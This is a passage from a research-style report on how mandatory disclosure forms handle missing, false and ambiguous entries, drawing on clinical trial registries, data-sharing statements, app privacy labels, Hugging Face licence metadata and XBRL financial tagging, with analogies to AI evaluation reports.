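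*Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026) compared registry records with journal articles for 92 trials related to knee replacement. Registry records omitted deaths for 23 of the 60 trials (38%) that started before the rule, but for only 1 of the 32 that started later. Journals had no such table, and their articles improved much less, with 87% omitting deaths before the rule and 78% after it.

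Other fields of medicine show a similar split. For hay fever and similar allergies, *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that all 10 trials completed after the rule included information on deaths in the registry, but only 4 of the 10 articles did. Before the rule, articles mentioned deaths more often than registry records did (17 of 35 compared with 4 of 35). Among COVID-19 drug trials, *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* found that 21 registry records stated that nobody had died, compared with 12 of the matching articles.

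The samples are small, but their results are consistent, and the journal articles serve as a rough comparison group because they cover the same trials, run by the same researchers in the same years. The researchers reported deaths far more often where the form had a table for them. However, Camasso and colleagues found no significant change in overall adverse-event reporting when the rule took effect. They scored each record out of seven, with one point for deaths.

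Of the 31 later knee trials that gave a death count in the registry's table, 28 reported zero and three reported at least one. Three of the journal articles also reported at least one death. The articles that didn't mention deaths were therefore mostly about trials in which nobody had died, and a reader who took the omission to mean that someone had died would usually have been wrong. The table's main benefit here was to replace a blank that readers had to interpret with an explicit zero.

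A reported zero, like an "Unreported" label on a software flaw, is reliable only if someone searched thoroughly. If a trial loses touch with a tenth of its patients, its researchers may honestly report no deaths when some of those patients have died.

### The five percent threshold

Sponsors may leave a non-serious adverse event off the registry's list if it affects less than about 5% of patients, and the record states the threshold used. The cut-off keeps the list readable, since a large trial might otherwise list thousands of headaches and colds, the kind of excessive, irrelevant disclosure that Grossman warned about.

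The 5% threshold can hide the most people in the largest trials, which are also the best at detecting uncommon side effects. In a group of 15 patients, one person with a rash is 6.7% of the group, so no side effect falls below the threshold. In a group of 10,000, a rash could affect 499 people and never appear in the registry.

The 5% reporting threshold can also hide a difference between treatments. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients on a drug feel dizzy, compared with 10 of 1,000 on a placebo. The drug has quadrupled the rate, but both rates are below the threshold, so neither has to appear.

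The terms a sponsor chooses also affect which adverse events it has to report. If 40 patients in a group of 1,000 have nausea, another 40 vomiting and another 40 stomach pain, then 12% have stomach trouble. The sponsor has to report this if it lists the events together as "stomach trouble", but not if it lists them under the three separate terms, and both descriptions are truthful. Researchers have plenty of freedom to split events this way, even by accident. Camasso and colleagues cite a review of 117 orthopaedic studies that used 572 different terms for adverse events, 53 of them for fractures.

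Camasso and colleagues checked whether records stated the threshold but did not measure how much fell below it, so it is unclear how much the threshold leaves out in practice. When a record states the threshold, readers at least know to conclude that an unlisted event was uncommon rather than that it never happened. A form for AI incidents that used a cut-off would also need to state it.

### Records that never arrive

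Validation rules apply only to submitted reports. The law generally gives sponsors a year after a trial's main data collection ends to report results. DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* checked compliance using records from January 2021. Of 8,863 trials with results due, 39.5% had reported on time and 68.8% had reported at all. An earlier study by the same group found that 40.9% had reported on time, so the on-time share had not improved.

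Their figures also show that a completeness score can mislead when it ignores missing reports. Sponsors must upload a trial's protocol and data analysis plan to finish submitting its results. Among trials with full results on the site, 99.1% had accounted for these documents. Only 107 of the 3,414 due trials without full results had uploaded any, so the share across all trials with results due is about 62%.

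Sponsors with little experience were the least likely to report on time. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors with no more than 11 registered trials reported 19% of their due trials on time, compared with 66% for sponsors with nearly a thousand or more. Large organisations can employ people who know the system. *Improving Timely, Accurate, and Complete Registration and Reporting of Summary Results Information* (2024), a report by CTTI, a partnership between the FDA and outside groups, includes obstacles described by 92 people who submit records or manage compliance. About half said that trial plans lacked outcomes specific and measurable enough to meet the registry's requirements. In those cases, a required field exposes a weakness in the research plan that a better form can't fix.

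Another 30% of respondents mentioned a lack of concern about the consequences of breaking the rules. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not represent everyone who files records, but such a lack of concern is plausible. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford University website with data updated in November 2026, tracks overdue trials because the FDA does not do so publicly. The agency does act in individual cases. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that it sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

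Europe has a similar problem with a newer law. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study that found half of all European medicine trials in breach of that law. The European Medicines Agency announced several measures in July 2026, after 20 health groups urged it to act.

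## Required declarations compared with the facts

Researchers have to check the answers in required fields against something outside the form to find out whether they are true. They have done this for medical researchers' statements about sharing data and app developers' statements about the personal data they collect, and have begun to do it for the licences that developers declare for AI models. Many of the entries were wrong or unsupported, but the share varies widely depending on what researchers count as a mismatch.

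### A required statement about sharing data

Since July 2018, journals belonging to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required every clinical trial report to include a data sharing statement. *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* (Taichman, Sahni and colleagues, 2017) announced the rule. Authors must state whether they will share the anonymised records of individual patients and, if so, which ones, when, with whom, for what purpose and how. Outsiders need these records to check a trial's results.

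The rule doesn't require anyone to share. One of the four model answers in the announcement is "No", followed by "Not available" and "Not applicable". The editors had concluded that the means to require universal sharing did not yet exist. But they warned that editors might consider the statement when deciding whether to publish, which gives authors a reason to answer "Yes".

*Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trial reports published in three leading medical journals between July 2018 and April 2020. All but one contained a data-sharing statement, and 334 (69%) declared that the authors would share data. Only two datasets, both from the same trial, were openly available on a journal's website.

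Most of the 334 articles did not include a promise to put data on a public page, so that last figure of under 1% is not a compliance rate. For 143, readers had to request the data from the authors, and for 78, from a company. Danchev and colleagues didn't test those offers by requesting data. They could check the 89 articles whose authors said they would place the data in a repository, and they found data from 17 (19%). Of the other 72, 37 had made access conditional on an embargo or on approval of the product, so the data may not have been due yet. The remaining 35 (39% of the 89) had no such explanation.

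The "Yes" and "No" answers also overlapped. Danchev and colleagues counted 153 articles as not sharing, but 34 of these included a statement that data might be available on request, which is close to what many of the "Yes" articles offered. A reader who compared only the yes/no answers would see a difference in openness that may not exist.

### Asking authors for the data

*Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021) tested what happens when someone asks for an article's data. BioMed Central, which publishes several hundred open-access journals, requires a data statement in every article. Gabelica collected 3,416 statements from January 2019 and requested the data for 1,792 articles that offered it on request in some form, emailing the authors and sending one reminder to those who didn't answer.

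| Outcome | Articles | Share of 1,792 |
|---|---|---|
| Author replied | 254 | 14.2% |
| Author sent data | 123 | 6.9% |
| Data were in a usable format | 118 | 6.6% |

Some authors who refused said that their patients had not consented to sharing or that an ethics committee prohibited it. Others had left the institution that held the data, and one had misplaced the dataset. Another asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" Eight of the 22 authors who wanted a signed confidentiality or data transfer agreement eventually sent data.

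A researcher with a specific need for the data would probably get it more often than this result suggests. Gabelica was studying compliance and had no plans to analyse the data, and one author declined for that reason. The emails went out about two years after publication, 77 bounced, and Gabelica did not pursue ten requests that required applying through a website.

A later study, *Data sharing in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (2026), had more success obtaining data but found the statements no more informative. It covered 217 trials in which groups of participants switch to a new treatment in stages, and the researchers obtained data for 35% of them. The rate was 34% both for trials whose authors had offered data on request and for trials with no clear statement. Gabelica found a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 619 anaesthesiology trials. One of the 24 trials with a sharing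 statement yielded data, as did 23 of the other 595 (4% in each group). Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak likewise concluded in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* that authors who promise data are no more likely to provide it than authors who promise nothing.

*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* found no association between the editors' rule and actual data sharing in ten leading journals. The few datasets the researchers retrieved came from trials with no sharing statement.

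Many of these authors may have intended to keep their promises before they changed jobs or lost the files, so the low rates don't mean that 93% of them lied. A promise isn't false on the day someone makes it, so no automatic check at submission could have identified the promises that authors would break.

### Apps labelled "Data Not Collected"

App privacy labels are easier to check because they describe what an app does now. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to list the personal data their apps collect and what they use it for. Google introduced a similar label in 2022. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that Apple says it has not verified the developers' answers.

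Apple's form distinguishes a missing answer from a "no". An app's page displays "No Details Provided" if the developer has not filled in the label, and "Data Not Collected" if the developer claims to collect no data. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps and found that 41.8% of those with labels claimed to collect nothing. The researchers did not test the apps, but they think many developers picked this answer because they had to pick one. Nearly all developers left their labels unchanged afterwards.

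Other researchers have run apps on real devices and recorded what they transmit. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that 68.6% of apps claiming to collect no data contacted a known tracking domain the first time they opened, compared with 91.4% of apps that disclosed some collection. The claim was therefore usually wrong, but it was still informative, because apps that made it were more than three times as likely to open without contacting a tracker (31.4% compared with 8.6%).

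*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) reports that 97% of apps labelled as collecting no data have a privacy policy that describes some collection, an even higher rate of conflict. This is weaker evidence because the App Store links to the developer's general policy, which may not match what a particular app does.

Three other traffic studies reached very different totals. Xiao and colleagues tested iPhone apps. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for the Apple Vision Pro headset. Apple provides no way to automate these tests, so the study used a small device that imitated a mouse and keyboard. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested Android apps from the Spanish version of Google's store.

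| Study | Apps | What counted as a mismatch | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 | Label omitted data or a purpose, or gave a wrong purpose | 67% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 | Label, privacy policy or machine-readable privacy file omitted or contradicted what the app sent | 58% |
| Moran and colleagues | 2,441 | Label omitted a category of data that the app sent | 7.7% |

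Xiao and colleagues chose apps partly because they used sensitive functions or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies, so 67% is not an estimate for the whole store. Xiong and colleagues counted an app as mismatched if any one of three documents was wrong. Labels directly contradicted the app's traffic in 64 of their 324 apps, or 20%. But 77 apps sent no data during the test, and 76% of the rest had a mismatch.

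The 7.7% for Android is probably too low. Moran and colleagues ran each app for only five minutes, and they warn that they checked fewer categories of data for labels than for privacy policies, where 22.5% of apps had an omission. Among apps with both a label and a policy, 52% had a policy that mentioned a category missing from the label, and 25% had a label that mentioned one missing from the policy.

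### Mistakes and misstatements

Recorded traffic can show that a label is wrong but not whether the developer knew, although where the data went is some evidence. Most apps contain software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components from other companies that display adverts or measure how people use the app. Apple holds the developer responsible for declaring whatever these components collect. In the games that Xiao and colleagues tested, 97% of the undeclared data went to other companies. In the headset apps, only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer itself collected.

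Developers who look for help with the label may get bad advice. Xiao and colleagues found 18 SDK guides on how to fill it in and compared them with the SDKs' traffic. Fourteen were incomplete, incorrect or vague. The guide for Flurry, an analytics SDK, did not tell developers to declare location, although Flurry collected precise location from 76 apps. A developer who followed that guide would have submitted a false label in good faith.

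Errors that make an app look worse also suggest confusion, because a developer has little to gain from declaring data collection that doesn't happen. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites evidence of both under-reporting and over-reporting on Google's store. According to *PrivPRISM* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 apps available for both iPhone and Android found that 60% had inconsistent labels. Some apps may behave differently on the two systems, but Apple and Google also use different forms.

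Even after researchers point out a problem, developers may disagree about what the categories mean. Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Five developers argued that their labels already covered the data, and four disputed how the researchers had classified it or whether the app had sent it. One thought "Usage Data" covered a device identifier sent to an analytics company, but Apple requires developers to declare such identifiers separately.

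Other cases are harder to explain as confusion. Xiao and colleagues found false labels on 15 apps from Appy Pie, a service that builds apps for other businesses. All 15 were labeled "Data Not Collected", although their privacy policies and descriptions disclosed some collection. Whoever filled in those labels could have found the correct answer in the apps' own documents. Xiao and colleagues also found 347 developers who gave "App Functionality" as the purpose for data that, according to the researchers' software analysis, they used for advertising. Users object less to "App Functionality" than to advertising, so this error helps the developer, but the software inferred the purpose and could have been wrong.

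The evidence suggests that misunderstanding causes more false labels than lying does, although nobody has measured how many are due to each. Clearer definitions can correct mistakes, and so can tools such as *Matcha* (2024), which helps developers create accurate labels while they write code, but neither stops developers from knowingly giving false answers.

### Licences on Hugging Face

AI developers make a similar declaration when they enter a licence in a model card's metadata, and Hugging Face displays whatever they enter. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute a model, provided they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice.

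*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models and datasets labelled with a permissive licence included the documents that the licence requires. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of 4,077 models and 96.5% of 1,015 datasets. Only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets had both the text and a copyright notice.

These labels are unsupported but not necessarily false. A developer who typed "mit" probably meant to let people reuse the model. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the omission still matters, because the missing text contains the permission and its conditions, and a company that relies on the label alone may be taking a legal risk.

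The researchers also contrast Hugging Face with GitHub, a site for sharing software, where 74.2% of applications had both documents. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because they took the licence from the metadata for Hugging Face but identified it from the files for GitHub. The GitHub sample therefore excluded any application with no trace of a licence in its files, while the Hugging Face sample could include models with none.

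An earlier audit by some of the same researchers comes closer to finding false declarations. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the applications that use them. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's developer dropped restrictions in the model's licence by applying a permissive licence to the application. Someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn that the restrictions exist.

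Auditors can't extend such checks to most models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that the metadata lists training data for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. When a developer leaves that optional field blank, an auditor has no dataset licence to compare with the model's. Kadasi and colleagues found that test scores present the same problem when a model card doesn't name the test data.

### Checking form and checking truth

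All of these entries would pass validation. "Yes" is a permitted answer about data sharing, "Data Not Collected" is an option on Apple's menu, and "mit" is a recognised licence name. The software can compare an entry with the form's rules and with other entries, but it cannot check what the app transmits or whether an author will answer an email.

A designer can require evidence along with the answer. Danchev and colleagues recommend that authors register a dataset in a repository by publication and give a date for its release. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), the researcher David Moher goes further, arguing that journals should stop accepting offers to share data on request and check access before they accept an article. *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* have recently made sharing data and code mandatory.

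Someone still has to check whether promised data are there. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten recalls an earlier study in which she and her co-authors found that data were missing for 29% of PLOS articles that promised them. That failure rate is substantial, but far below the 93% for authors who offered data on request in BioMed Central journals.

When evidence is too bulky or confidential to attach, an inspector can test a sample. The software that Xiao and colleagues built takes about three minutes per app, so 100 phones could test all 366,685 apps in their collection in about eight days. In practice, many apps would crash or require a login, and the software missed about four in ten of the problems that human testers found. To tell users how far to trust its labels, a store would need to test only a sample of apps. A random sample of 300 "Data Not Collected" labels would be enough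 to estimate the share that are false to within about six percentage points.

Sampling deters dishonest reporters only if those caught are penalized. Suppose a store tests 2% of its apps each year and detects 60% of the false labels among them. A developer with a false label then has a 1.2% chance of being caught, so to deter the developer, the penalty has to be more than 83 times the gain from the label. If the store tests 20%, a penalty of just over eight times the gain is enough. Penalties can also reduce honest mistakes, but only if developers respond by finding out what their components collect.

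The hypothetical chatbot company could apply the same methods to its form. If the form required test logs, an engineer who falsely claimed 20 runs by an expert team would also have to fabricate the logs, and an auditor could examine the logs in a few randomly chosen reports.

### Holding authors to a false statement

Even a false declaration has some value, because it puts a claim on record that others can hold the author to. A researcher who never mentioned data sharing breaks no promise by refusing. In *The gap between promise and reality*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Brown and colleagues describe a case where a published statement helped them. A research team refused to share data, citing ethical approval and patients' consent. The journal's editor asked the team for documents from its ethics board. After discussions with the board, the team could share anonymised data under an agreement.

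In another case, a European court ruling on data transfers to the United States prevented the authors from sharing their data as promised, and the journal published a correction to the statement. The data remained unavailable, but the correction gave later readers an accurate entry. Among the headset apps, the developer of a sunset-prediction app also revised its label, declaring a user identifier after Xiong and colleagues reported their findings. Apple reproduced the findings, but the study reports no action by Apple against the developers.

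These are individual cases, and others ended differently. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues also dealt with an editor who called their request reasonable but claimed to have no authority to enforce it. They think editors can retract an article over a broken promise. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which published their account, responded that its guidelines do not include a broken promise as a reason for retraction.

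Nuijten describes a trial in *JAMA Psychiatry* whose authors had promised to upload the data to a named university repository, with access after 12 months for any purpose. The embargo had passed, but nine months of emails to the authors produced nothing. The journal replied that it encourages data sharing but does not require it. Nuijten considers that irrelevant, because the journal does require a data-sharing statement and this one was untrue. The journal could have published a correction or a formal notice of concern.

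The wording of the field affects how easy such a complaint is to make. The trial's authors had named a place and a date, so Nuijten could show that they had broken their promise. Authors who offer data "on reasonable request" can always reply that a request is unreasonable, as one group in effect told Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues when it declined to take part in further analyses "without a clear rationale". A form that requires a location and a release date lets an editor check in a few minutes whether authors kept their word, though it doesn't make them more honest.

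## Menus, custom tags and yes/no flags in XBRL financial reports

Investors' software often reads the numbers in a company's accounts one at a time, without the surrounding headings and sentences. People who prepare accounts in XBRL, the tagging language the SEC requires, therefore have to record that context as menu choices, custom tags and true/false answers. If they omit something or choose a poor match, the data can mean something different from the printed page.

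### How a company tags a number

Suppose the chatbot company sells shares to the public and has to file accounts. Its accounts list 2026 services revenue as 48.2 in a table headed "in millions of dollars". The company would record that figure in several parts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept (what the number measures) | Revenue |
| Company | The company's registration number |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
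| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 48200000 |
| Rounding | To the nearest 100,000 |
| Dimension | Segment: Services |

The concept comes from a *taxonomy*. The *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025), the SEC's manual for its EDGAR filing system, defines a taxonomy as a set of reporting concepts and the relationships among them. A *dimension* narrows a figure to one part of the business, such as a product or a region.

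It is easy to record an amount at the wrong scale. The SEC staff's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024) requires companies to record the full amount, so "twenty thousand" becomes 20000, not 20. If the chatbot company recorded 48.2, software would read its annual revenue as 48 dollars and 20 cents.

Plus and minus signs cause errors because each standard money tag has a built-in direction. One of the guide's examples is treasury stock, the shares a company has bought back. A balance sheet may show it as a deduction, such as "(500)", but the tag takes a positive 500, and a separate label makes software display it that way. A preparer who entered -500 would record a negative amount of treasury stock, even though the printed page looked right.

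The rounding entry is a small compulsory caveat that shows how precise the company's figure is. The SEC also forbids companies to add digits that don't appear on the page. In one SEC example, earnings per share of 1.28 from continuing operations and 0.01 from discontinued operations appear beside a total of 1.30, and the company must leave the rounding gap as it is.

### What software assumes when a dimension is missing

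The chatbot company's tag doesn't state a region. *Technical Considerations for the use of XBRL Dimensions 1.0* (Warren, Garbellotto and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case, in which revenue can be broken down by region and segment and the default region is "All Regions", so software reads a services figure with no region as worldwide services revenue.

This kind of default lets software combine figures that have a dimension with figures that don't. In an example from XBRL International's technical specification, *XBRL Dimensions 1.0*, a company reports a gross profit of 100 million yen with no product stated, and another of 50 million yen for cars. It also reports taxes of 35 million and a net profit of 65 million, without dividing either by product. Software treats the 100 million as covering all products, so it can check that 100 − 35 = 65 and leave out the cars figure.

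A preparer may forget a dimension. If the chatbot company meant to report services revenue of $30 million for the Americas but left out the region, software would read $30 million as the worldwide figure, making the company look smaller. A program could detect the conflict if the company had also tagged the true total of $48.2 million, but otherwise the error would probably go unnoticed. In a safety record, the same mistake could make a system look safer, because "no harmful answers in English" would become "no harmful answers in any language".

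Even a careful preparer can't mark a figure as a total by tagging it "All Regions" when that is the default value. The specification prohibits stating the default in a report, and software must raise an error if it appears. A reader therefore can't tell whether the preparer meant a figure as a total or forgot to tag its region.

Warren and colleagues recommend that the default always be the natural total, because a default applies to every figure that doesn't state the dimension, even where the dimension is irrelevant. If "less than 1 year" were the default for loan maturity, software would also attach it to revenue. "All maturities" would look odd beside a revenue figure but would do no harm.

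Companies also need to keep the standard defaults. XBRL US, a non-profit that publishes automated checks for American filings, has a check for companies that replace one, because it says users assume the same default for every company.

### Zero, nil and no entry

Defaults fill in missing dimensions, but XBRL has no default for a missing figure. A company can also report an item as *nil*, which means the item is in the report but has no value.

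| Record | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company reported an amount of zero. |
| Nil | The company included the item without giving an amount. |
| No entry | Nothing about the amount. The item may not apply, or the company may have overlooked it or used another tag. |

A dash in a printed table could mean zero or no amount, so the preparer has to decide which to record. The choice affects averages calculated from the data. Suppose four of ten companies report legal costs of $5 million each, two report zero and four have no entry. The average of the six reported amounts is $3.3 million, but a program that treats missing entries as zeros would calculate $2 million.

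Data can also go missing after a company submits it. According to the SEC, EDGAR can accept a filing but remove an exhibit that contains errors. If that exhibit holds the tagged data, a researcher who downloads the data might blame the company for an omission that EDGAR caused.

Some XBRL dimensions let preparers write in their own value, such as a customer number, instead of choosing from a list. The specification doesn't allow a default for these dimensions, but XBRL US's *Nil Values on Typed Axis* (2018) reports that preparers often enter nil to represent one. Its check treats every such entry as an error.

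When a company files a notice under the SEC's item for material cybersecurity incidents, the EDGAR filing system issues a warning unless at least one cybersecurity tag has content that is neither nil nor empty. A single uninformative sentence in one of those tags would satisfy this check.

### Choosing from the standard list

A standard tag can be a poor match for a figure even when its name looks right. The SEC's guide warns preparers that the name is only a memory aid and that they should rely on the tag's definition and the accounting rule it refers to. If several definitions fit, they should choose the narrowest.

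Sometimes even the narrowest available tag is too broad. The guide notes that depreciation, amortization, impairment and depletion can form eleven combinations, and that the standard list might not have a tag for each. A company that reports only depreciation may therefore have to use the tag for depreciation and amortization. The number is correct, but a reader who sees only the tag can't tell that it includes no amortization.

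In its *Structured digital reporting factsheet 2025*, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, describes British company accounts that contain amounts with the wrong sign or scale and tags whose accounting meaning doesn't match the facts. The FRC also found many cases in which companies left out "mandatory" tags, such as the one for their principal place of business, or didn't tag information in enough detail. The requirement to use mandatory tags is evidently not always enforced.

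The factsheet doesn't give the number of errors, so we can't tell how common each problem is. The FRC advises companies to look at their previous accounts in a viewer that displays the tags, and to review the tagging themselves even if they pay another firm to do it. This suggests that people miss errors because they don't check the tags. A director who reads only the printed page would see a correct loss in brackets and have no reason to suspect that the data recorded a profit.

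### Custom tags

American companies may create their own tag when no standard tag fits, but not just because they dislike a standard tag's name. In an example from the SEC's guide, a company that calls its gross profit "gross margin" keeps the standard tag and changes only the label that readers see.

Custom tags make companies harder to compare. Suppose three AI companies earn money by licensing their models. One uses a standard tag for licence revenue, and the other two invent "ModelLicensingIncome" and "RevenueFromModelWeights". A program that adds up the amounts under the standard tag would include the first company's revenue and miss the other two. The FRC notes that analysts at best have to work out what a custom tag means, and at worst leave it out.

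*Anchoring* reduces this problem by linking a custom tag to a standard one with a related meaning, usually a broader one. If both companies anchored their custom tags to "revenue", a program could include the amounts in total revenue, but it still couldn't identify the two tags as describing the same activity. A wrong anchor can also misclassify an amount, for example by placing licence revenue under gains from selling property. The FRC found that companies commonly anchor their custom tags incorrectly.

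In 2020, the average rate of custom tags in American annual reports was between 19% and 21% in each size class the SEC tracks, up from between 16% and 18% in 2019. The rate fell in 2021 for every class except smaller reporting companies, and was steady in 2022. It fell in most classes in 2023, and in 2024 it fell in every class except the one containing the largest companies. The counts since 2021 appear to include tags for text, which earlier counts left out, so the newer rates are not directly comparable with those for 2020.

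XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) calls the falling rate of custom tags a sign of progress and credits better tools and guidance. It suggests that the standard list may still lack tags that the largest companies need. The rate would also fall if companies were forcing unusual items into standard tags that don't fit, so the decline alone doesn't show that tagging has improved.

### What custom tags reveal about a company

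Some research suggests that custom tags can help readers. In *Xbrl tag extensions and tax accrual quality*, Walton, Yang and Zhang (2021) found that companies with a higher share of custom tax tags had higher tax accrual quality, a measure of how well the tax a company records matches the tax it pays. They argue that custom tags can draw attention to unusual tax activities, especially when a company uses many tags overall. They also say their results suggest that the standard list needs more tax terms.

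However, a study by Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash, described in FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity with XBRL*, found that companies with more tags and more custom tags had more complex and lower-quality accounting. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts’ information environment?* examined what happened after the SEC made companies tag the individual numbers in their footnotes. Analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings became more accurate and closer to one another, but these improvements were less likely where companies used custom footnote tags.

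These results don't necessarily conflict, because companies create custom tags for different reasons. One company may have a tax arrangement that the standard list doesn't cover, while another may not have searched the list properly. An unusual company is also harder to forecast whatever tags it uses, so the studies can't show that custom tags cause bad forecasts.

Additions to the standard list can help separate the two reasons. When a new standard tag appears for an item that companies had been tagging themselves, those that had lacked a suitable tag should switch to it, and those that keep their own tag are more likely to be careless. If Walton and colleagues are right about useful custom tags, the link between custom tags and better tax accounting should be strongest among companies that switch.

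Designers of AI evaluation reports face a similar choice. A menu of standard tests makes models easier to compare, but a developer that finds a new kind of failure needs somewhere to report it.

### Whether detailed tagging led companies to disclose more

Tagging rules can affect what companies disclose as well as how they label it. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, studied the American rule that made companies tag each number in their footnotes, which explain details such as loans and taxes. Companies had previously tagged each footnote as a single block of text. They disclosed more numbers in their footnotes under the new rule, even though it didn't require them to.

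The SEC introduced the rule in stages, which created a comparison group. Companies with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands had to start detailed tagging for periods ending on or after 15 June 2010, and smaller companies started later. In *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, Blankespoor (2012) used software to count the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports from 2006 to 2010. Of these, 323 were the first annual reports with detailed tags.

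Blankespoor found that the companies with detailed tagging had added about 135 numbers to their footnotes, roughly 7% of their average, after adjusting for footnote length, company performance and other differences. The increase was significantly larger than any change among companies that had not yet started detailed tagging.

Some of the new numbers could have been zeros that companies entered in blank cells, because complete tables are easier to tag again the following year. Blankespoor recounted without zeros and still found an increase of about 125 numbers relative to the other companies. Other accounting rules also changed during the period, but the difference was still about 112 after an adjustment for text about derivatives and financial instruments. When Blankespoor tested 2008 as a false start date for detailed tagging, the difference disappeared, as expected if the tagging rule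 caused the increase.

The largest companies may still have changed for reasons that didn't affect smaller ones. In the 2012 version, the average company with detailed tagging had $18.9 billion of shares in public hands, compared with $1 billion in the comparison group. The results were weaker when Blankespoor compared companies of more similar size. In the 2019 version, Blankespoor matched companies that had adopted detailed tagging with similar ones that had not, used two other methods to isolate the rule's effect, and still found an increase.

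Blankespoor argues that companies added numbers because they expected more people to use them once software could read them. This fits the unravelling argument, because readers have to notice that a number is missing before they become suspicious, and software that lines up competitors in a table makes gaps easier to see. Differences between companies support the explanation. Those with many analysts or large institutional investors, who were presumably already studying the footnotes, added about 90 numbers, while other companies added about 180.

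Another possibility is that tagging reminded accountants of things they had left out. Someone who checks the footnotes number by number against a standard list might notice tags for details the company hasn't given. The list would then work like the prompts that DocML gave to people writing model cards. To test this, a researcher could ask some accountants to go through the standard list without publishing any tags, and see whether they added numbers too.

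The count doesn't measure whether the footnotes became more accurate or more useful. Blankespoor acknowledges that extra numbers can be noise investors have to sift through. A company could add 135 correct but trivial amounts and still leave out one that would worry shareholders.

### Yes/no answers about cybersecurity

American companies must describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. The SEC's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Taxonomy Guide* (2026) provides tags for the description and turns six parts of it into *flags*, which can only be true or false. Three of the flags have a matching tag for the text that explains the answer.

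| Statement that the company marks true or false | Matching tag for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Its processes for cybersecurity risks are part of its overall risk management | Yes |
| It engages outside assessors, consultants, auditors or others in those processes | No |
| It has processes to oversee cybersecurity risks from its service providers | No |
| Cybersecurity risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to | Yes |
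| Particular managers or committees are responsible for these risks | Yes |
| Those managers or committees report to the board about the risks | No |

The difference follows the wording of the disclosure rule. For the three flags without a matching text tag, companies must state only "whether" something is true. A company that once hired a consultant for a day can give the same answer about outside help as one that pays a team to attack its systems every month.

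The fourth flag covers both past and expected incidents. A company that lost a month's sales to an attack and then fixed the weakness would answer "true". So would a company that has never had a serious incident but expects one soon, or one that has had a serious incident and expects another. Investors would need two flags to tell these cases apart.

A "false" answer can also be ambiguous. A company may answer "false" to the first statement because it manages cybersecurity separately from other risks or, much worse, because it has no process for managing cybersecurity at all. Anyone who reads the description can probably tell which reason applies, but a program that counts true and false answers can't distinguish the two.

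To answer, a company marks a passage in its report and attaches "true" or "false" to it. Readers can then compare the flag with the passage, though the two can disagree, as they do in the SEC's own example. The SEC sets the fifth flag, which covers whether managers are responsible for cybersecurity, to "false" for a sentence that says a deputy officer is responsible. According to the guide, "false" means there is "no such reporting relationship", and the sentence does describe a group that reports to another officer and not to the board. That would justify "false" for the sixth flag but not for the fifth. Companies that copied the example would appear to have no managers responsible for cybersecurity.

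An absent flag is hard to interpret too. The guide's sample report leaves out two of the six flags, the ones about outside help and reporting to the board. A reader can't tell whether the imaginary company would have answered "false" or had not addressed those points. According to the guide, a tag's inclusion on the list doesn't mean every company must use it.

The SEC designed notices about particular attacks differently. They have text tags for the nature, scope, timing and impact of each incident, and another for information that is unavailable or not yet determined. A company still investigating an attack can therefore report what it doesn't know, whereas with a true/false flag it would have to guess or say nothing.

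That design works less well for numbers, because companies must tag each amount separately but the cybersecurity list has no standard tags for amounts. A company that reports how many customers an attack affected has to invent a tag, so software can't easily compare the figure with those from other attacks.

### Restatement check boxes

American annual reports also have two flags for mistakes in earlier accounts. The first records whether the accounts correct an error. If the answer is "true", the second, a conditional field, records whether the restatement led the company to analyse whether to recover executives' pay. EDGAR checks that the two answers are consistent.

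| Error corrected? | Pay analysed? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| False | No entry | Accepted |
| True | True or false | Accepted |
| True | No entry | Warning |
| False | True or false | Warning |
| No entry | No entry | Warning |

A company with no correction has to record "false", so readers can tell a "no" from an oversight. When the first flag is "false", a missing second flag is also easy to interpret, because its question doesn't apply.

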